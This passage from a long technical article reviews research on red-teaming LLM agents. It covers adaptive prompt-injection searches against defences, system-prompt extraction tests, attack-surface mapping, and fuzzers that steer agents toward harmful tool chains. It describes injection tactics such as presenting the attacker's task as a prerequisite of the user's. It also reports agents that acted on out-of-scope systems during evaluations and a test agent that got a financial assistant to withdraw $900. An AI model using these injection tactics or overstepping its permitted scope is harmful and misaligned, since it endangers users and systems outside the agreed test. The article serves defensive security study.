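The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers had already trained to resist injections, so two defences were in place. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so it couldn't show whether either defence helped. The search attack's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that Spotlighting did help. Even so, a low score against the fixed attack gave almost no indication of how the system would fare against an attacker who could revise the injection.

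One successful approach was to present the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search attack, which succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares many people's combined results with a single run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

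The 12 defences don't include systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted data. Nasr and colleagues left these out because an injection couldn't have altered the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit fewer tasks, but their protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

### The 2026 replications

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small open models, with seven defences and the undefended model. The success rate of the most successful attack on each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B.

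The increase agrees with the earlier result, but its size is hard to interpret. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, so some of the rise could come from that selection. He, Wang and colleagues also present a defence that trains the model to check whether its next action serves the user's request. They report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. This is a stronger test than most defences get, but the defence's designers ran it themselves, and outsiders have yet to try their own attacks.

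*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler situation, a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. Their attacker sent ten prompts per round. It mutated the best earlier prompts, exploited patterns in the chatbot's replies and tried strategies it had rarely or never used.

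After 25 rounds, most of the nine configurations still looked fairly strong. The researchers then continued the attacks for up to 500 rounds, or until one obtained nearly everything. Input filtering lasted 39 rounds, plain security instructions lasted 49, and markers around the user's text lasted 84. Ranking the system prompt above the user's text lasted 247 rounds, and repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt lasted 277. Scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped, so a short test would have given little warning.

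Only the two configurations with output filtering leaked nothing. The filter is application code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. Prompts can't disable it because it runs outside the model. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

The perfect score is limited evidence of the filter's security because the filter and the scoring program both look for exact matches, so the scoring program could hardly find a leak that the filter had missed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a reworded or encoded secret. They also saw attacks reveal information through changes in the chatbot's refusals, without the secret appearing in a reply. The experiment supports putting security checks outside the model, but it doesn't establish that this filter would stop a determined attacker.

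It also understates how well one of the losing configurations performed. With every defence except the filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and leaking one whole secret would have scored 0.30, so no attack obtained one.

### Are so many attempts realistic?

Real attackers don't have unlimited attempts. A company can limit the number of messages, suspend suspicious accounts and investigate repeated failures. Deep and colleagues' longest successful campaign took 277 rounds, or about 2,770 prompts, and many companies would have noticed it well before the end.

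Nasr and colleagues answer that they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, and that one which falls to a day of ordinary computing shouldn't count as secure. Their data also show that many successful attacks didn't need a huge number of queries. When the search attack succeeded against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 14 queries. Across all the combinations of models and defences, the median ranged from 13 to 110. These figures leave out the cases in which the attack failed.

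An attacker who can buy the same assistant as the victim can also refine an injection on their own account and send the victim only the finished version. This is harder with a company's internal agent, which an outsider can't query freely. A public product faces many attackers at once, and a successful prompt can spread among them.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the attacker's information. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider wouldn't normally see. Yet the attack had a 76% success rate against MELON, one of the secret checks, even when the attacker didn't know the defence was there. Full knowledge of the defence raised the rate to 95%.

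The sensible number of attempts therefore depends on the product. A tester can report ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@100 from the same run, and the owner can use the figure that best matches the product's rate limits and likely attackers. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is of little use to the owner.

### Costs and blind spots

An adaptive test can take far more queries than a fixed one. The search attack allowed up to 800 queries per scenario, so testing one model with one defence on 80 scenarios could take 64,000 agent runs, compared with 80 for a fixed injection. GCG, an older attack that needs access to the model's internals, makes 256,000 queries to optimise one short piece of text. He, Wang and colleagues used the 40-case subset because running every adaptive attack on all 420 cases would have cost too much.

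Nasr and colleagues also found large differences between repeated searches, but they ran only one search per scenario when comparing the search with people. The search failed in about nine scenarios that people had broken, and another run might have succeeded in some of them. One unsuccessful run is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if it used many queries.

Results also depend heavily on the attacker model. When Deep and colleagues tested three commercial models without added defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. But each model attacked itself, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Claude was the most resistant target or the least effective attacker. Attackers also tend to settle on a few techniques, so a long run may try fewer techniques than its length suggests.

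More attempts don't reveal weaknesses in an attack route that the tool never tries. In the AgentDojo experiments, the researchers chose the harmful goal and where the injection would appear, and the search improved only the injected text. Deep and colleagues' attacker worked only through the chat window. If a support agent can issue refunds and also reads incoming email, a tool connected only to its chat window won't test whether an email could trigger a refund, even if it adapts for 500 rounds.

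## Mapping what an agent can reach

Reconnaissance-driven testing starts with an attack surface map, which records the agent's entry points, tools, permissions, data stores and outputs, and the links between them. For example, to find out whether an email could trigger a refund, a tester has to know that the support agent reads email and can issue refunds.

### The formal attack surface

The term "attack surface" comes from conventional software. Michael Howard of Microsoft and two colleagues compared seven versions of Windows by counting twenty kinds of feature that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts. They used expert judgement to give more weight to the more likely targets. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) replaced the list with a definition that applies to any program.

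They place a system in an environment that consists of a user (the potential attacker), a store of shared data, and other systems. The attack surface is then the triple

⟨M, C, I⟩.

M is the set of methods (pieces of the program's code) through which data enters or leaves the system. C is the set of channels, such as network sockets, over which someone can connect to it. I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files and database records, that persist between runs and that an attacker may also be able to read or write.

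For a support agent, M includes the function that fetches emails and the one that sends refund orders to the payment service. C includes the chat window's connection to the server, and I includes stored tickets. Stored data matters because an attacker can plant an instruction in it well before the instruction takes effect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, mentions delays of hours or days.

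Manadhata and Wing prove that if a developer adds methods, channels or data items to a system without removing any, the set of potential attacks grows. But their model counts any sequence of actions in which data crosses the system's boundary as a potential attack, even if it is harmless. A large attack surface therefore doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. The attack surface also depends on the environment, so connecting an agent to one more service can enlarge it even if the model and its prompt stay the same.

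An entry point is direct if it receives data from outside the program and indirect if it receives data from another part of the program. In ordinary code, a developer can trace which functions a login name reaches. An agent gives text from many sources to one language model, which can then write the arguments of any tool call. Unless code prevents it, every tool is an indirect entry point for every email and document the agent reads. A tester therefore can't judge risk well from a list of tools alone, and also needs to know the links and checks between them.

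### The agent as a graph

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, record these links as a graph. Each node is a component of the agent, such as a tool, a memory operation or the interface to the model. An edge means that one component calls another, passes data to it or controls whether it runs. The researchers then attach suspected weaknesses to the nodes, along with guardrails such as input checks and requests for human approval. A candidate attack path is a connected sequence of nodes

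p = (N_entry, …, N_crit)

that starts where untrusted content can enter and ends at a critical operation, such as running a command or querying a database. Security researchers call the place where attacker-influenced data enters a source, and the operation where it can do harm a sink.

This graph describes one agent's code. A company's map should also include the accounts whose permissions each tool uses, the data stores that several agents share, and the other agents that read this one's output. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* advises testers to list agents, orchestrators (the programs that assign work to agents), tools, data sources and trust boundaries before attacking. The list should also cover every external input, including retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

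Some of this work can be automated. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes ATAG, which extends an older attack-graph generator, MulVAL. ATAG adds the connections between agents, rules for how they interact, and a database of language-model vulnerabilities.

Some edges on a map are more certain than others. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) labels edges with terms such as "may_data_depend_on" and "may_guard", because code can suggest, without proving, that an input reaches an operation or that a check protects the operation. A tester who records how each edge was found can later see which ones still need confirming.

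### Asking the agent

The easiest way to start mapping what an agent can reach is to ask it, which requires only an ordinary user's access. In *Next Generation of Red Teaming for LLM Agents*, a post for the company Promptfoo, Klein gives a sample conversation in which an attacking agent asks the target what services it provides, how it creates support tickets, and what data that requires. The target names its ticket tool and lists the three fields the tool accepts. Klein compares this to running nmap, a program that lists the services open on a network.

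An agent's answers about its tools may be false. It can leave out a tool it was instructed to hide, or describe one it doesn't have. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) lists choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters among the errors agents make, and tests whether they can recover. An agent that makes these errors when using its tools could plausibly make similar ones when describing them, though the experiment didn't measure that.

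Even an agent's honest answer about what it can reach has gaps, because the model has only the information in its training, prompt, tool descriptions and conversation. That usually doesn't include the permissions of the database account behind a tool, or who reads the messages the agent sends. Fogel objects that questioning an agent produces a list of capabilities without showing which combinations are dangerous.

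### Watching what happens

Fogel prefers to give the agent a request and look for side effects. The tester checks whether a file appears, a database record changes, a message arrives in another system or a webhook (a web address where one program receives automatic messages from another) fires. A side effect confirms a connection even if the agent doesn't mention the connection.

Observing what an agent reaches requires logs or test accounts on the connected systems, so the tester usually needs the owner's help. Reads are harder to detect than writes because they don't change the data, so the tester has to look for them in the database's log. Observation also misses anything the test requests don't trigger. If an agent contacts a second payment service only for refunds above $1,000, a test with a $20 refund won't reveal it.

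Testers can also instrument the agent itself. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent program. The resulting graph links the agent's fixed capabilities to what it did while running. An auditor can start from a suspicious event and trace it forward to later decisions, stored memory or other agents. The graph covers only recorded runs, so it too misses behaviour that didn't occur in them.

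### Reading code and configuration

An auditor who reads the source code can find the large-refund branch without triggering it, but this requires much fuller access. Lv and colleagues assume that the auditor has the agent's code, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guardrails, and can run the agent in a controlled environment.

Cui measured how much a program can recover from code alone. The analysis covered 67 open-source agent repositories and took 51 minutes on a laptop. It listed 23,866 security-sensitive operations and found evidence of a link from an input to the operation for 41% of them, though this proportion varied greatly by type of operation. Some of the other operations may have no such link, so 41% isn't the share of existing links that the analysis found.

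| Operation | Evidence of a link from an input |
|---|---|
| Writing files | 84% |
| Reading files | 65% |
| Calling external tools | 11% |
| Controlling a browser | 2% |

The analysis recovered little about how inputs reach external tools and browsers, which are central to what many agents do. It also found no explicit evidence of privileges for any of the operations. Permissions often depend on how a company deploys the agent and may not appear in the code. The analysis can also miss tools that a program registers while running. Cui's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but it acknowledges these gaps.

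Many of the links that do exist are harmless. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours and classed one as a confirmed vulnerability and another as a possible one. The other 20 didn't qualify because of protections or limits on use.

Lv and colleagues had a much higher yield when they examined five open-source coding agents. They combined code analysis with public reports of vulnerabilities in similar components, and marked 535 nodes as potentially weak. After removing duplicates, they had 70 paths from an entry point to a critical operation, and tests along those paths confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. An agent called Goose had 303 of the 535 nodes but only 12 of the 70 paths, so counting potentially weak nodes would have been a misleading guide to where to test.

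The two papers chose their cases differently and may also have applied different standards. One of the 44 vulnerabilities involves Aider, a coding agent that can fetch web pages. A project's README file presents an internal cloud address as a source of documentation, and Aider requests the address without checking where it leads. This is a real flaw with an official identifier, but an outsider would need the user's cooperation to exploit it. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches the address, and in the researchers' test the user's own instructions also told it to fetch the address.

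A separate test provides better evidence that the whole procedure helps. Lv and colleagues collected 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and their system found 15. They also ran the system's underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, three times on its own, and it found none, two and two. These low counts make it unlikely that the model was just recalling published reports. The test doesn't show how much the map contributed, because the full system also uses outside vulnerability reports and runs multi-turn tests. In another experiment, on Aider, removing the graph and its paths reduced the number of vulnerabilities found, as did removing any of the other main components.

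### From an order query to a deployment

Fogel gives the example of a customer-support agent, but doesn't name a company or report a test. Talking to the agent reveals that it can look up orders. Further reconnaissance shows that its database account can read every customer's orders. The agent can also escalate a ticket through a webhook that posts to an internal channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Another agent monitors that channel for commands to deploy software.

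The full path runs from the customer's chat to the support agent, then through the webhook and the Slack channel to the deployment agent. The three ways of mapping would uncover different parts of it.

| Fact | Asking the agent | Watching side effects | Reading code and configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent queries the order database | Probably | Yes, in the query log | Yes |
| Its account can read all orders | Unlikely | Only if a test requests someone else's order | Yes, in the database permissions |
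| It can post to Slack | Perhaps, if asked how it escalates tickets | Yes, if a test escalates a ticket | Yes |
| A deployment agent reads the channel | Unlikely | Only if testers also watch that agent | Yes, but in the other agent's configuration |

With good questioning, the support agent might reveal its Slack connection, much as the agent in Klein's conversation revealed its ticket tool. The deployment agent is much harder to find because the support agent's prompt and code don't need to mention it, so someone has to ask who reads the channel.

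The map doesn't prove that an attack would work. An attack would succeed only if the support agent copied the customer's words into its escalation message, the deployment agent accepted that message as a command, and no person or program blocked it. With the map, a tester can check each of these conditions, which someone who only sent prompts to the chat window would have had no reason to do.

The missing limits on the database account create a shorter path, from a customer's question to other customers' orders. Klein explains that well-built applications close this path in ordinary code, which takes the customer's identity from the website's login session and fetches only that customer's orders, regardless of the model's output. Without a map that recorded this check, Promptfoo's Crescendo attack kept prompting such an agent to reveal another person's orders, which the agent had no way to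 do.

### Ranking the paths

A large agent can have more paths than a team has time to test, so the team uses threat modelling to rank them by how easily an attacker could reach the sink and how much damage would follow.

Manadhata and Wing estimate damage from the privileges an attacker would gain, and effort from the access rights the attacker would need. A resource clearly ranks above another if it offers more damage for no more effort, or the same damage for less. This rule can't rank the support agent's two paths, because triggering a deployment would do more damage than reading orders but also take more steps. For such cases, Manadhata and Wing propose using the ratio of damage potential to effort.

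Lv and colleagues combine severity and length in one score:

Priority(p) = 0.7 × V(p)/V_max − 0.3 × L(p)/L_max.

V(p) is the sum of the severity scores of the weaknesses on path p, and L(p) is the path's length. V_max and L_max are the largest values of V and L among the paths being compared.

Suppose that the path to the orders has three nodes and one weakness with a severity of 7. The path to deployment has six nodes and two weaknesses, with severities of 5 and 9. The scores are

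- orders: 0.7 × 7/14 − 0.3 × 3/6 = 0.20
- deployment: 0.7 × 14/14 − 0.3 × 6/6 = 0.40

and the tester would start with the deployment path. But if the tester had found only one weakness on that path, also with a severity of 7, the order path would lead by 0.55 to 0.40. The ranking can therefore depend on how thoroughly someone has looked for weaknesses. The formula also has no separate term for the harm at the end of the path. Lv and colleagues tested all 70 paths, so their results don't show whether the ranking works.

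OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging severity by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effects persist across sessions, whether they can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo them. The deployment path is severe by several of these criteria. Promptfoo's planner gives most weight to the owner's priorities, according to Klein. For an insurer whose chatbot can look up claims and find doctors, the claims history is the obvious target. Identifying that target requires knowledge of the business that may not be in the code.

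### Testing through the product

After choosing a path, a tester still has to decide where to send the attack. Fogel argues for sending it through the interface customers use, because the finished product changes both what reaches the model and what happens to its output.

The product may rewrite the conversation before the model reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically condenses the conversation when it fills 95% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, uses a specially trained model to summarise the work so far when one agent hands over to another. A summary could remove the harmless early messages that a gradual attack such as Crescendo depends on. It could also keep a planted instruction but omit that it came from a stranger's email.

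An agent's output can cause harm after the model has finished writing. An image link in the reply can leak data when a browser loads it, and another program may run code from the reply. An agent with lasting memory can store a planted instruction and follow it in a later session.

Testing through the customer's interface matters more for some of these problems than for others. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks to the system's API instead of directly to the model, and using the same models, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. If the product's own API sits in front of the code that filters and summarises messages, a test through that API gets realistic inputs without a browser. Checking whether a browser loads the image still requires the real interface. Even the real interface may not show that a database record has changed, so the tester has to check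 the database.

Some tests work better if they bypass the model. OWASP AI Exchange advises sending forged tool calls directly to the access controls, since a rule that exists only in the system prompt won't reliably withstand prompt injection. If the agent searches a document collection, testers should also query the index with different users' credentials. The index fails the test if it returns a document the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use it.

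Testers should upload planted documents through the normal process and confirm that a search retrieves them before testing the model's response. Otherwise, an attack might fail only because the agent never read the document. Similarly, the guidance recommends checking that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Its plan for penetration tests covers the model's reasoning, tool execution, the infrastructure and the messages between agents.

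### What two vendors document

Promptfoo's reconnaissance, as Klein describes it, lists the target's tools and probes whether its actual capabilities match the declared ones. A planner then produces a ranked list of attacks. On a deliberately vulnerable agent that the company uses for internal tests, the planner scored a tool that let any user run database queries at 0.98. The system also stores what it finds, so a patient's ID from one attack can help with the next.

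*Introducing Lasso's Expanded Automated AI Red Teaming* (Elkaim, 2026) describes a rival product from Lasso. Its reconnaissance agent tries to identify the target's underlying model, system prompt, any memory or document search, and connected tools. The product can also find agents through their owner's Amazon and Google cloud accounts. According to Elkaim, this also reveals the agents' guardrails and configurations, which the product can then use in its tests.

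Promptfoo relies mostly on the kind of questioning that Fogel finds insufficient, while Lasso also uses configuration data. Lasso's scan includes more than 300,000 fixed attacks and a set of multi-turn attacks as well, so it spans all three generations.

Both posts advertise their companies' products. The features may well exist as described, but the posts don't show how well they work. Neither reports how much of a known system the reconnaissance found, or how many more vulnerabilities the tool found with reconnaissance than without it.

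### Tools that appear later

Some agents have no fixed list of tools to map. *ComplexMCP* (2026) tests agents on a large collection of tools. In one arrangement, the prompt describes all the tools. In another, the agent begins with a search tool that returns the tools most relevant to its task. If a tester asked this agent what it could do, its answer would depend on what it had searched for. The tester would have to map the whole catalogue and find out who can add to it.

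Ordinary agents also change, so Elkaim recommends a new test when the model or system prompt changes, when an agent starts to accept free-form text, or when the owner connects a new data source or service. She says Lasso can repeat its reconnaissance and tailored attacks in 15 to 20 minutes, compared with up to two hours for a full scan.

A team that rescans an agent only when that agent changes can still miss a new path. In Fogel's example, the deployment agent's owners could start reading the Slack channel without telling the support team. The support agent would not change, so no new scan would be triggered. Since no map is complete, the OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to set minimum coverage before the test and to report untested areas as findings.

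### Tests that do real damage

Probing can change the system the tester is trying to map. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026) describes the company's own product testing a financial assistant. The attacking agent presented a withdrawal as a harmless trial, and the assistant reported that it had withdrawn $900. Palo Alto Networks calls the withdrawal real and irreversible, citing the transaction ID in the assistant's reply. The assistant could have invented the ID, so only the payment records could confirm that money moved.

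Reconnaissance can have side effects before an attack begins. Klein's sample conversation ends with a request to open a critical support ticket, which staff might spend time on. A copy of the system with dummy data avoids this problem, but the map is reliable only if the copy has the same connections and permissions as the original. Testers can keep the production configuration and substitute test customers and a payment service that moves no money.

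An agent that runs tests may also act on systems it has no permission to attack. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed cases in which agents had acted on systems outside their scope during capability evaluations, which are meant to measure what models can do. These cases show a hazard of using agents as testers, but not how often red teaming products do the same.

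The hazard matters for reconnaissance because its purpose is to follow connections. In the support-agent example, the path passes through a messaging service that another company runs and ends at a system that another team may own. The map should therefore record who owns each part and whether they have agreed to the test. Network rules and restricted credentials can then keep the testing agent to the parts whose owners have agreed. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker protection, especially since the agent reads whatever the target sends back, which could also contain an injection.

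## Testing the mapped paths

A mapped path shows what might go wrong, but the tester still has to get the agent to follow it. An agent's language model chooses tools as it works, so it may use different tools for the same request on different runs, whereas an ordinary program usually sends the same input along the same route.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, writes it to a file and executes the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let a stranger's web page supply code that runs on the user's machine. Testing this path requires the agent to take all four steps in order. It might instead summarise the page, save the file under a name that the last step doesn't look for, or stop to ask for permission.

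When Wu and colleagues tried requests that spelled out the steps of a chain, the agent completed the whole chain in only 27% of runs. The chains in this sample averaged 4.7 tools, so an agent that got each call right 76% of the time would complete roughly 27% of them.

Paths traced through code can also be impossible to exploit. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an older program called LLMSmith on 20 agents. LLMSmith reports a vulnerability when it can trace a path through the code from user input to a sink. Only 10 of its 342 reports were real. Some of the paths didn't exist, some led to operations whose inputs users couldn't control, and checks in the agents' code blocked others.

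### How ChainFuzzer tests a path

ChainFuzzer, which Wu and colleagues released in March 2026, is a grey-box tester, meaning it relies on partial inside knowledge of the target. It uses the description, interface and source code of each of the agent's tools, and it records the calls the agent makes.

ChainFuzzer first searches the source code for sinks, meaning operations that run commands or code, query a database, request a web address or fill in a page template. It counts a tool as a sink tool only if the tool's inputs can affect the sink, so it ignores a tool that always runs the same command.

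ChainFuzzer works backwards from each sink tool. It links two tools directly if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, and indirectly if one saves data that the other can later read or run. In the patch example, the execution tool is the sink, and it connects to the file-writing tool through the saved file. The download tool supplies the file's content, and the search tool supplies the address to download from.

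These rules also produce chains that no user would want, such as summarising a document and then creating a database index, so a language model removes them. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that 714 of the 740 links were correct and that 183 of the chains had no incorrect links. This shows that most of the listed chains are real, but not how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

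In the next stage, a language model drafts a request that asks the agent to carry out the chain's steps in order. ChainFuzzer runs the agent on this request and records a trace of its calls, their arguments, the results and any errors. A model then compares the trace with the intended chain to identify what went wrong. ChainFuzzer revises only the part of the request that caused the problem, so the steps that already worked are likely to keep working. For example, if the execution step failed because there was no file, the revised request tells the agent to save the download before running it.

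It repeats this until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out. On the 200 sampled chains, the repairs raised the share of successful runs from 27.05% to 95.45%, equivalent to raising the success rate of each call from about 76% to 99%. Five successes in a row is a fairly easy standard, since a request that works 87% of the time has an even chance of succeeding in all five runs. The 95.45% comes from ten separate runs per chain, so it is better evidence that the repaired requests are reliable.

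Finally, ChainFuzzer tests the sink. It puts test data either in the user's message or in content that a tool reads, such as a web page, and checks whether the data reaches the sink. For most kinds of sink, it also checks for a visible effect. If the model blocks the data, ChainFuzzer tries variations. On 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, variation raised the share of successful trials from 18% to 89%. This sample inflates the benefit because Wu and colleagues drew it from vulnerabilities that the full system had already triggered. The whole experiment gives a fairer comparison, in which ChainFuzzer found 132 vulnerabilities without variation and 365 with it.

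### What the 365 vulnerabilities are

Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications whose agents ran on GPT-5.1. The work took 68 hours and 121 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 3.4 hours and 6 million tokens per application.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools in the 20 applications | 998 |
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a reliable request | 2,213 |
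| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that needed several tools | 302 |

All but one of the applications had at least one vulnerability. The 302 make up 83% of the 365 vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that testing each tool separately misses many. But there are more vulnerabilities than sink tools, so some must end at the same tool. One fix at that tool could close several, so the number of separate coding mistakes is probably well below 365.

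In 225 cases, the test data came from the user's own message. Whether this is a security problem depends on who the user is. If a company hosts the agent, a customer who can make it run commands may be able to take over the company's server. If the agent runs on the user's own computer and is meant to run the user's commands, this may not be a failure. Cui's study of agent code used a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

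The other 140 cases used outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, as in an indirect prompt injection. But ChainFuzzer also wrote the user's request and revised it until the agent reliably followed the chain. A real victim would have to make a request that leads the agent through the same chain. The language model's plausibility check makes this more likely, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary requests trigger these chains.

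The choice of sinks also limits what ChainFuzzer can find. The sinks cover familiar coding flaws but leave out most misuse of business functions. For example, a support agent's refund tool may send its order to the payment service through an ordinary web request. ChainFuzzer checks web requests for a destination that the attacker has changed, so it would miss a fraudulent refund sent through the correct payment service. To cover refunds, a tester would have to add them as a sink and write a check for them.

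### AgentFuzz and the path inside the code

AgentFuzz, built by Liu and colleagues, also starts from sinks in the source code. It follows paths between functions inside the agent, whereas ChainFuzzer follows data from one tool to another.

The names of functions along the path often reveal what a component does. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a search component with "PermissionCheck" in its name. A language model uses such names to write a first request that should lead the agent to the right component. AgentFuzz then runs the agent and scores the request to decide which ones to develop further:

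F = 0.5 × S + 0.5/x − P.

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the intended path. The distance x is the number of steps in the code between the sink and the nearest point the run reached. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same request or path, so that it tries others.

If AgentFuzz uses the formula as printed, S matters far more than distance. A perfect S rating adds 5 points, while a run that stops one step from the sink gets 0.5 for distance. In Liu and colleagues' ablation tests, AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with the full score, 27 without S, and 26 when it chose requests at random, which suggests that distance helped little by itself.

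Sometimes the agent reaches the right component, but a condition in the code blocks the sink, such as a check that the input contains a certain word. AgentFuzz uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, and puts the result into the request. A tester who only talked to the agent would have to guess the word.

The 34 vulnerabilities affected 14 of the 20 applications. Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 34 could be exploited, although 14 of them required extra work to get past the model's instructions or safety training. Many developers had relied on a prompt to block dangerous requests, even where they could have added a check in code.

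The paper reports a recall of 97% for AgentFuzz, which found 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities. But most of the known vulnerabilities are ones that AgentFuzz itself had found. Liu and colleagues also examined 83 of the 794 sink locations that AgentFuzz hadn't flagged, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, about ten of the 794 would be vulnerable, and recall would be around 78%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case, but 97% is probably too high.

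The vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed was in Devika, a coding agent. Devika stores the attacker's text during one message and passes it to the sink only during the next. ChainFuzzer's indirect links are meant to catch such delayed effects, at least when the text passes through a file or database.

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies a similar method to a different kind of harm, in which requests make an agent use up its computing resources. Its tool, AgentDoS, analyses how an agent acquires and releases resources, then writes requests that make the agent consume too many. It found 36 vulnerabilities across 16 of the 20 agents it tested.

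### Tool sequences as feedback

Many fuzzers for ordinary software look for new behaviour without aiming at a particular sink. They record which branches of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches a new branch so they can modify it further. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that branches are a poor guide to an agent's behaviour because the important decisions happen inside the language model. The surrounding code may run much the same whichever tool the model picks.

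VeriGrey therefore records the sequence of tool calls. It keeps any injection that leads to a new sequence, even if the attack fails. It then creates one variation of that injection for the new sequence, another if the sequence includes a new tool, and another if it includes a new step from one tool to another.

Suppose an agent has so far only searched the user's email and then replied. An injection leads it to search the email, check the calendar and reply. This adds a new tool, new steps and a new sequence, so VeriGrey creates three variations. If the next injection makes the agent check the calendar before searching the email, only the step and the sequence are new, so VeriGrey creates two.

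VeriGrey also passes a record of the agent's tool calls to the model that writes the variations. An injection that the agent ignored needs to be more convincing, while one that the agent tried and failed to follow may need clearer directions. A testing tool that checked only the agent's final reply might not be able to distinguish these failures.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Each task had an average of 8.7 attack goals, and VeriGrey could run the agent up to 100 times per task to try to achieve them. A goal counted as achieved if the agent carried it out at least once. They compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer, which changed injections without using the agent's tool calls as feedback.

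| Agent's model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 points |

The paper's summary describes the result for GPT-4.1 as "33% additional efficacy". That figure is a difference of 33 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 88%. The gains on the other two models are much smaller.

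Tool sequences account for only part of the gain. VeriGrey also presents the attacker's goal as a necessary part of the user's task, much like the successful injections against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. An ablation with GPT-4.1 separates the effects of the two techniques.

| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
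| Without tool-sequence feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Without linking the attack to the user's task | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |

Removing the feedback lowers the success rate by 11.1 points, and removing the link to the user's task lowers it by 26.7 (the paper prints 25.8, which doesn't match its totals). The wording of the injection therefore matters more overall, but feedback doubles the success rate on hard goals, many of which take several steps. This makes sense because keeping partial progress helps a search most when an attack needs many things to go right.

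Of the four defences Zhang and colleagues tried, a "tool filter" that removes paths worked best overall. Before the model reads any outside content, the filter asks it which tools the user's task requires and blocks the rest. On a third of the benchmark, this cut VeriGrey's success rate from 69.7% to 17.4%. With no attack present, the agent solved 82% of user tasks with the filter and 85% without it. Another defence, repeating the user's request, lowered VeriGrey's success rate only to 65.2%.

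The researchers also set ten attack goals for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. VeriGrey achieved nine and the black-box fuzzer six. The researchers had allowed all the agent's actions in advance, so users who have to approve each command would be better protected.

VeriGrey needs less access to an agent's internals than ChainFuzzer or AgentFuzz. The tester adds a little logging code wherever the agent calls a tool, and doesn't need to analyse the rest of the code. But like the search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo, VeriGrey must be given an entry point and a harmful goal.

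### Learning a graph during the attack

*T-MAP* (2026) presents a tool that builds part of its map as it attacks. It tests agents connected to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. The attacker is a malicious user who writes the request, a different threat from VeriGrey's planted injections.

T-MAP starts with the definitions of the agent's tools. After each run it updates a graph in which an edge means the agent called one tool directly after another. Each edge stores how often that step worked or failed, and why. Suppose going straight from download to execution has failed nine times out of ten because no file had been saved, while going through the file-writing tool has usually worked. The model that writes the next request receives this record and can include an instruction to save the file first.

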